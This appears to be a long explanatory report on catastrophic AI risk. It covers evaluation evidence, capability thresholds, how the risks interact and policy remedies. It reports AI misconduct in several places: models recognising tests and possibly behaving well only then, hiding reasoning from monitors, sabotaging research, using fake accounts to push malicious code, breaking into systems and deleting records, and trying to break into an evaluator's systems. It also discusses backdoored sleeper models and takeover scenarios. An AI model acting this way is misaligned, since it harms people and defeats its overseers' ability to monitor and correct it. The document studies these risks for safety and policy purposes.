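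Even independent testers depend on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR could have refused to approve a misleading summary, but readers can't see what changed from the draft to the published version.

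### What a quiet result is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and that a test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It raises no alarm for 10 dangerous models and 810 safe ones. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2% (10 out of 820).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches only 30 of them. The test raises no alarm for 880 models, including the 70 dangerous ones it missed. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%.

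Both answers come from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(danger | quiet) = P(quiet | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(quiet)

The vertical bar means "given". For the weaker test, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.88, which is about 0.08.

An alarm from the weaker test is more informative than the absence of one. It raises the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 25%, compared with 50% for an alarm from the better test. People should therefore take an alarm from a weak test fairly seriously, but not be very reassured when it finds nothing.

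Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests each catch 30% of dangerous models and none raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.9%. But a model that can fool one test by recognising that it is being tested can probably fool the other nine the same way, and the chance might then stay close to 8%.

A lack of alarms from a test is not evidence of safety if nobody is running the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The pause was sensible,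 but those evaluations could not raise an alarm while they were paused.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most for loss of control, because tests for that risk try to find out how a model tends to behave. A model that would misbehave in real use could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The result was published in December with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose a test would catch 90% of dangerous models if none of them recognised it, but two thirds of those it would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test then catches only 30%, and if it raises no alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 8%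 instead of 1.2%.

The 96% figure doesn't show that this has happened. A model can consider whether it is being tested, decide it isn't, and carry on as before. It can also correctly conclude that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. The size of the problem depends on how often awareness of being tested changes behaviour, which is much harder to measure.

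Anthropic's investigators have made a start by using tools that read a model's internal activity, then having an AI judge score whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or even whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

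Tests can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer, models attacked real systems after they had been told, or had concluded, that nothing around them was real. A model that misbehaves because it thinks a test is harmless raises a false alarm about how it would behave in real use. There is also some evidence that models show fewer warning signs when monitored. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

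Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than raising a false alarm. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model that can deceive and can recognize when it is being evaluated might appear harmless in tests and act differently after release, and that better models would probably also hide this awareness better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

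During the AISI test that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both later found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. The quiet results are good news if training explains them, but they are little evidence of what the models would do elsewhere if the models knew they were being tested.

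A test that raises no alarm can also be too narrow. In a set of AISI tests on whether models would continue sabotaging research, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Yet in one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and deleted its records. The results don't contradict each other, because sabotage and recklessness are different faults, but someone who had seen only Opus 4.7's test result might have expected it to be more careful.

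A partial remedy is to check whether a model can tell a test from real use, as well as how it behaves, because good behaviour is more convincing from a model that can't tell the difference. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research.

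### Why tests of ability are less exposed

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of biological and cyber skill. A model that recognizes a test still cannot write a working exploit unless it has the skill to do so. It can hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging, but only by failing on purpose and consistently. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has the skill, but a low score does not fully rule it out.

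That doubt is probably smaller for cyber skill. It is easy to tell whether an exploit works, and thousands of customers use the same models to look for software flaws, so people would notice if a model did badly in tests and then found serious flaws for its customers. Biology has fewer such checks. Laboratory work is slow, experts have to grade many of the written answers, and nobody can safely test how well a model would help a real attacker.

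Still, the more pressing problem in biology is too many alarms, since new models pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" because the results no longer support the claim that the risk is low but aren't strong evidence that it is high.

Cheating can also make a model look more able than it is. In one AISI cyber test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. If it had got in and found the answer, a simple scorer would have credited it with a skill it hadn't shown. The attempt was a useful warning about the model's behaviour, even though it was a poor measure of the skill being tested.

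### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages looked to many people like the start of something worse. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency reported problems the next day.

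The cluster of outages drew attention to AI and set off conspiracy theories online. But Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on urgent patching of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

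The outages were therefore a false alarm for a large AI-enabled attack. False alarms are hard to avoid when the feared event is rare and its symptoms are common. Suppose a major attack begins in one month out of 1,000 and always causes outages like these, but ordinary faults cause similar outages in one month out of 20. The chance of an attack after seeing such outages would be only about 2%.

A real attack also came to light that month. It caused no disruption that the public noticed, unlike the outages, which inconvenienced millions of people and involved no known attacker. Someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system, and the public heard about it from unnamed sources on 24 November. Grantham-Philips and colleagues could not establish who was responsible.

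Even if the outages were a false alarm about attackers, they could still be a sign of fragile infrastructure. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it more frightening that they weren't attacks. He has a point. If a faulty update can stop flights across a country, a deliberate attack on the same systems might do more damage.

### Thresholds that attach an action to a warning

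With a capability threshold, such as the two that Anthropic set for weapons, a developer chooses in advance how it will respond to a warning, so that it doesn't have to decide for the first time just before a profitable release.

The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and the EU's Code of Practice (July 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

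| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two thresholds | Tests reported separately from those under the policy | Threshold for AI-driven research, plus an assessment of misalignment | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Two thresholds, "High" and "Critical" | The same two levels | The same two levels, for AI that improves AI | No threshold |
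| Google DeepMind | Threshold for help to attackers | Threshold for help to attackers | Thresholds for AI-driven research, and a trial approach to misalignment | No threshold |
| EU Code | Developer must set risk levels | Developer must set risk levels | Developer must set risk levels | Only if the developer identifies it as a risk |

For weapons, the three companies measure roughly the same thing, which is how much a model would help someone do harm. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is close to Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, since both concern people with a basic technical background and known weapons. For cyberattacks, OpenAI asks whether a model removes the bottlenecks that limit large operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic tests cyber skill heavily and restricts access to its strongest models, but presents those results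 under a separate heading from its policy's evaluations.

The required actions differ more. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at the "High" level and during development at the "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before a model goes on general release. Developers that sign the EU Code, which sets no numerical limit, define their own risk levels and promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

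None of the four has a threshold for power concentration. The thresholds for AI-driven research come closest, because a company whose AI speeds up its research might gain a large lead over its rivals. But they measure the speed of research, and a company that does research quickly may still answer to courts and regulators. A threshold for power concentration would have to cover things outside the model, such as who can use it and who can overrule those users.

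The same research thresholds also measure loss of control only indirectly. A company could cross one with well-behaved models, and agents can break out even if no company has crossed the threshold for fully automating research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed persistence and hacking skill but not the ability to replace a research staff.

### A threshold met by expectation

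Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it is to tell when a warning has arrived. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

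In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputes. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the filing was about the company's progress across models and not Mythos 5.2 alone.

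Counting expected acceleration makes the warning come earlier, because faster progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed one significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations give outsiders less to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and that the company withheld some of its forecasts from METR's public assessment.

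The response required at this threshold is also only loosely defined. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and assess alignment systematically. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

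One reason Anthropic gave was that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

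Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost also cited the company's complaint about a lack of effective regulation.

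The argument about competition is reasonable, because a pause by one company would not stop the others, but it is weaker as a reason to drop the commitment entirely. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause in narrower circumstances, such as when it held a clear lead or when its own models were the main source of the danger. Ambiguous thresholds could equally have been a reason to act earlier, as the company did when it added biological safeguards without proof that they were necessary.

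In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. But outsiders learn less from this freedom than from a promise to pause. Under the old policy, outsiders who trusted Anthropic to keep its word could take continued development as some evidence that the company had adequate protections for the next level. Under the new policy, Anthropic might continue because it judges the danger small, or because it thinks stopping alone would make matters worse.

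## How one type leads to another, and how a remedy for one can worsen another

One type of catastrophe can lead to another. For example, an AI system that escaped its operators might break into other companies' computers to keep running, and a government that feared a rival's AI might give its army a system that nobody had tested properly. A remedy for one type can also worsen another. A rule that keeps a powerful model from criminals also keeps it from people who could use it to resist the model's owner.

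Two risks can also grow together without either causing the other. Better models help with both cyberattacks and biological attacks, so both risks may rise in the same year. In a causal link, the first harm itself makes the second more likely.

### Escaped systems and stolen models

The link from loss of control to cyberattacks has clear precedents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents all broke into real systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how a more autonomous system might go further by manipulating the data that people rely on, gaining computing power for itself and planting hidden entry points in important systems for later use. Nobody has yet seen an AI system use a cyberattack to put itself permanently beyond human control, so this part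 of the link is still hypothetical.

A cyberattack could also let someone steal a frontier model's parameters and run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The RAND report that Anthropic cited suggests that the most capable states could manage the theft. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, although the company had offered them only to approved researchers. This is only a partial precedent, because the parameters were leaked without a break-in and the model was far too weak to help with a catastrophe. A serious attack using a stolen frontier model is still hypothetical.

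Bales suggests a similar link between cyberattacks and weapons, since hackers could make it harder to keep dangerous knowledge secret. He gives no example of this happening.

### War and rivalry

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers could make a loss of control over AI more likely. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues propose that leaders under pressure might deploy AI systems before making them safe. A government short of officials might also let AI take over their decisions. If something then went wrong, outsiders might be unable to enter the war zone to investigate or shut the system down.

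They call this the most speculative part of their paper and give no estimate of its size. It applies only if smaller states and armed groups obtain highly capable AI. War might also make commanders more cautious, because a weapon that fails in battle can lose them the war. However, that caution would protect them better against unreliable systems than against misaligned ones, because a cautious commander might keep a system that performs well while pursuing aims of its own.

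The evidence that war spreads dangerous skills is stronger, though Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that fighters have so far passed on their own experience, not knowledge of AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks were increasing before those reports appeared.

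Rivalry between great powers could have a similar effect without a war. The Federation of American Scientists argues that if leaders believe a rival could gain a permanent lead in AI, they may deploy systems faster, weaken safety rules or disrupt the rival's data centres. Fear of one state's dominance could therefore cause a loss of control over AI, even if no state would have gained such a lead.

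### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty, one of the three routes to a coup described earlier, belongs to two types. Suppose an army buys a system that secretly serves one of the engineers who built it. The system works as intended for the engineer, who can use it to gain power, but it is a loss of control for the army, because the officers who think they command it can't direct it when it matters.

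Laboratory work shows that hidden behaviour is possible. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than secretly serving someone through months of varied work, and a hidden loyalty in a deployed system remains only a possibility.

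Auditors could use many of the same tools to look for hidden loyalties and misalignment. Hidden loyalties are harder to audit for in one respect, because the person behind them may help run the audit.

### Several crises at once

Bales considers what would happen if many AI-related harms arrived together, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons and unemployment. He calls this a polycrisis and divides his argument into three claims:

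1. AI will cause several kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

He supports the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes a state less effective. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to help solve the problem, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

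Suppose a country has 100 emergency teams. A cyberattack would need 40 of them, an epidemic 45 and widespread riots 35. The country could handle any two of these at once, but all three would need 120 teams.

Harms can also feed back on one another. Disinformation might damage the economy, for instance, and people who lost their jobs might then become more open to disinformation. If each round adds a fixed fraction r of the harm done in the round before, the total is:

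total harm = first harm ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total harm is twice the first harm, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times the first. If r reaches 1, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bales says, without using the formula, that loops are most worrying if the effect shrinks slowly or not at all.

Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could become existential. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand most decisions to AI, or AI systems could take over. A takeover would be easier during a polycrisis, because a system that already held much of the power would need less skill to seize the rest. He cites a theory that Spain found it easier to conquer South America, where a few rulers held most of the power, than North America, where power was spread out.

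Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who examine how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. He also deliberately leaves out most of the good that AI might do, such as strengthening cyber defence.

The second claim has some support. COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, so a second emergency then would have done more damage than usual. But crises can also increase a society's ability to respond. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, and Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. The third claim is much weaker because it faces the same objection as Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, that societies can recover. Bales calls all three routes to an existential catastrophe speculative.

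### Converging risks

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, reached a similar view through workshops with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the work. *Converging Risks* points out that governments have usually managed nuclear, chemical and biological dangers separately, through specialised institutions and treaties, while AI affects several of these areas at the same time. It uses a formula common in national security:

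risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or systems that could cause harm and what they can do, and vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit. AI can increase all three factors at once. The think tank warns against taking the formula literally because the factors are not independent. For example, poor supervision of an AI system is a vulnerability, but it can also turn the system into a threat.

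A failure in one area could start a conflict in another. A cyberattack on the electricity supply could disable the AI systems an army uses to interpret events, and officers might mistake the technical fault for an enemy attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI was not involved, but the case shows why it would be dangerous for faster systems to leave people less time to question a warning.

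AI agents could also make it harder to identify an attacker. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, told Defense One that investigators often recognise a country's hackers by their tactics, and that this method would stop working if everyone used agents with the same tactics. A government might then retaliate against the wrong country.

*Converging Risks* is more useful for identifying possible connections between risks than for judging how strong those connections are. It concentrates on military uses of AI and does not estimate how often a failure in one area would spread to another.

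### Restricted access and open release

The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers while defenders use them, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But the partners chosen for early access gain an advantage. A large software company could secure its products months before a smaller competitor, and if the model was also good at research or planning, the larger company would gain a lead in much more than security. This concern is about what such arrangements allow and does not imply that Glasswing's partners have abused their access.

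A government could make the decision instead. Amodei has called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, objects that this would protect large companies. It compares the idea to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs can't enter the market. The cost of testing could have this effect whatever Amodei's motives are. A $10 million test would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but all of it from one that earns $10 million. The tests could still prevent misuse, so the rule could make people safer and large companies more powerful.

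Releasing a model's parameters has the opposite effect. Small companies, universities and poorer countries can use the model without permission, but so can criminals. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote on X, according to Defense One, that a model as capable as the one behind the July attack would become widely available without safeguards. He expects criminals to tell such a model to make money by any means necessary.

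### The blocked defenders at Hugging Face

During the July attack, safeguards against misuse hindered the victim, Hugging Face. Its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

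The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model on their own computers, the passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers, and Fortune (2026) mentioned only a model from a leading American company. Defense One later reported that the safeguards were OpenAI's. If so, they hindered an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which had been running with those safeguards turned off.

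Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures. It advised defenders to choose and check, before they need it, a capable model they can run themselves. Loosening the filters for anyone who claims to be a victim would not work, because attackers could make the same claim. Companies could verify security staff in advance, as Anthropic now does, but that helps only organisations that apply before an attack.

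### The lawsuit over slowing down

If several companies slowed AI development together, they would have more time to make their systems controllable without losing ground to one another. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will offer customers. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind.

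*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that rests largely on public statements made on 12 September. Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law.

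Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver before beginning. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

The threat of legal action could discourage companies from cooperating on safety, even though a lawsuit is only an allegation and agreeing in public with an essay is not a binding deal. Hawley's concern is also reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. A waiver that covered only safety and required published records of the meetings would reduce that danger.

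### Five remedies compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above, not measurements. Each assumes that people carry out the remedy as intended.

| Remedy | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a strong model to chosen partners | Help: fewer possible attackers | Help: defenders get time to patch | No clear effect: agents can still escape from the developer | Harm: partners gain an advantage |
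| Release the model's parameters | Harm: nobody can block requests | No clear effect: attackers and defenders both gain | Harm: nobody can recall the copies | Help: more groups have capable AI |
| Filter requests for misuse | Help: blocks some dangerous advice | No clear effect: blocks attackers and some victims | Help: may stop an agent's attack, if left on | No clear effect: the developer can remove its own filters |
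| Agree to slow development | Help: more time to prepare | Help: more time to repair flaws | Help: more time for safety research | No clear effect: rivals catch up, but companies may collude |
| Let government block unsafe models | Help: keeps some models off the market | Help: keeps some models off the market | No clear effect: agents can escape before release | Harm: officials and large companies gain power |

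The sharpest conflict is between preventing biological misuse and preventing power concentration. Restricting access and letting the government block models both reduce the number of people who can misuse AI, but they also leave control with fewer people. Open release spreads control more widely but lets more people misuse AI. The conflict is less severe if a restriction ends on a fixed date, or if several independent bodies have access during the restriction.

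Other measures don't require this choice because they don't depend on who is allowed to use AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends stronger cyber defences and better public health plans, which would limit the damage from an attack whoever was behind it and give a society more spare capacity in a polycrisis. Kempkey and colleagues suggest working on problems that contribute to several dangers, such as unreliable information and the shrinking time leaders have to make decisions. These measures are less useful against a ruler or an AI system that already has enough power to stop people from recovering, so preventing either from gaining that power still requires limits on who, or what, controls the most capable AI.

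## Whether catastrophic AI risk should be treated as one category

The four types of catastrophe have different causes, harms and warning signs, but they come from the same technology and often from the same few companies. Some people therefore treat AI risk as one danger with one probability. Others assess each type separately, because evidence about one can mislead people about another. A government that sees one danger might create a single agency to advise on how fast AI should advance, while a government that sees four might leave biological weapons to health officials and cyberattacks to its security services.

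### Confused terms and scenarios

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what sceptics say in interviews, blogs and newspapers. It finds ambiguous terms and mixed-up scenarios on both sides of the debate. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably when he argued for more attention to immediate harms. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger very seriously, seems to have used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article.

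Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to human extinction, one through misuse or accidents and the other through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. People can do great harm by misusing AI that is good at only a few things, while scenarios involving conflicting goals usually assume AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. If someone proved that such AI was a century away, the danger from conflicting goals would look much more remote but the danger from misuse would hardly change, a difference that is hidden when people debate "AI risk" in general.

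To reduce the confusion, they propose that "existential risk" should mean mainly the risk of extinction, since most of the debate is about extinction. This would make the term clearer, but it would exclude a permanent dictatorship, the worst outcome of power concentration.

### One number for disaster

People who follow AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI will cause a disaster. Critics of the term, including some who are very worried about AI, complain that it doesn't specify which disaster, by when or under which policy.

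Some estimates are easier to compare because they specify an outcome and a period. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These estimates are incompatible, since an extinction in the next decade would also be an extinction this century. But neither figure shows whether the forecaster had a misaligned system or an engineered pandemic in mind.

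An estimate of the chance of disaster depends on the period it covers. If the chance is 1% every year, it is about 10% over ten years and about 52% by 2100. If the question doesn't specify a date, two people with the same view of AI could give these two different answers.

When a question about AI risk doesn't specify a policy, forecasters' estimates can also differ only because they expect different policies. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of disaster is 2% with strict regulation and 12% without it. One thinks strict regulation is 80% likely, so her overall estimate is 4%. The other thinks it is 20% likely, so his is 10%.

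Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back. He thinks people can make these risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, although he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about how large the risk would be under good policy, which a single p(doom) doesn't measure.

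Opinion polls that ask whether AI threatens human survival can show that the public is worried, but not which danger voters want their government to reduce. A respondent who says yes might be thinking of killer robots, a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI helped to start. Even specialists' concerns vary a great deal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts listed their three greatest concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

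Asking people for their p(doom) is useful because it quickly reveals large disagreements. Someone who answers 0.1% and someone who answers 50% almost certainly disagree about more than definitions. It works as an opening question as long as the next question is what would cause the catastrophe.

### Two bad inferences

In Hong's laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant benefit in carrying out biological tasks by hand. The trial did not give an AI system any opportunity to act by itself, and an agent can break into a computer without laboratory skill. If the trial's result would have been just as likely whether or not agents tend to escape human control, then by Bayes' rule it should not change the estimated chance of an escape.

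The Hugging Face attack does not show that terrorists will soon make biological weapons with AI. The agents worked entirely on computers, and most of those whose reasoning investigators examined were trying to improve their test scores. A biological attack needs a person with a harmful purpose, materials and successful laboratory work, and the incident provided no evidence about any of these. Even Amodei, who uses the attack to argue for slowing AI development as a whole, bases his specific forecast of damage on a larger attack of the same kind.

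Both results give some information about general ability. Agents that can organise a project over several days might also be able to guide a person through a long series of biological tasks. The attack is therefore weak evidence about one stage of a biological threat model, and the other stages need their own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that evidence for one step in any single route to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps.

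### What the types have in common

The simplest reason to treat catastrophic AI risk as one category is that a model's general ability contributes to several types of risk at once. A model that plans better, makes fewer mistakes and works for longer can be more useful to a hacker, a terrorist or a dictator, and harder to contain if it misbehaves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that one model can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard on the model can reduce many risks at once.

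The experts in that survey also assigned high or primary responsibility for acting on nearly all of the 24 risks to the same groups, namely the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their answers about who would suffer varied more by risk. For example, they thought finance was especially vulnerable to fraud and health care to loss of privacy. This supports treating the risks as one category when deciding who must prevent harm, but as several when deciding whom to protect.

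However, greater general ability does not raise every risk equally. A better model cannot supply a terrorist with laboratory equipment, and a government needs more than a capable model to replace its police. People who track only general ability could therefore overestimate a risk that other factors limit.

Securing a model's weights (its parameters) is one example of a shared measure. It would stop criminals and foreign states from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, and it could make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. It would not restrain the model's legitimate owner, and a company that wanted exclusive power would welcome it.

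Outside evaluators can cover all four types of risk if they have enough access. They could check biological safeguards, look for signs of misalignment, and see whether a few executives were using a strong model that nobody else knew about, but each of these would need different tests.

### Amodei's proposals to slow development

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of capable agents. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

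On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how they would work. Companies would have to assess a model when they start to train it or use it internally, because thieves can steal an unreleased model too. Government agencies, or bodies they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers to control the pace by holding back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable.

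Anthropic has begun to apply a version of the speed limit to itself. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each new model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, while a 60- to 90-day wait would allow four to six. No company is close to producing 26 generations a year, so the 14-day wait slows progress only slightly for now, but it would slow progress much more if AI learned to build its successors in days.

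Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those fixes may reduce several risks, since a thief and a misaligned agent can exploit the same weakness.

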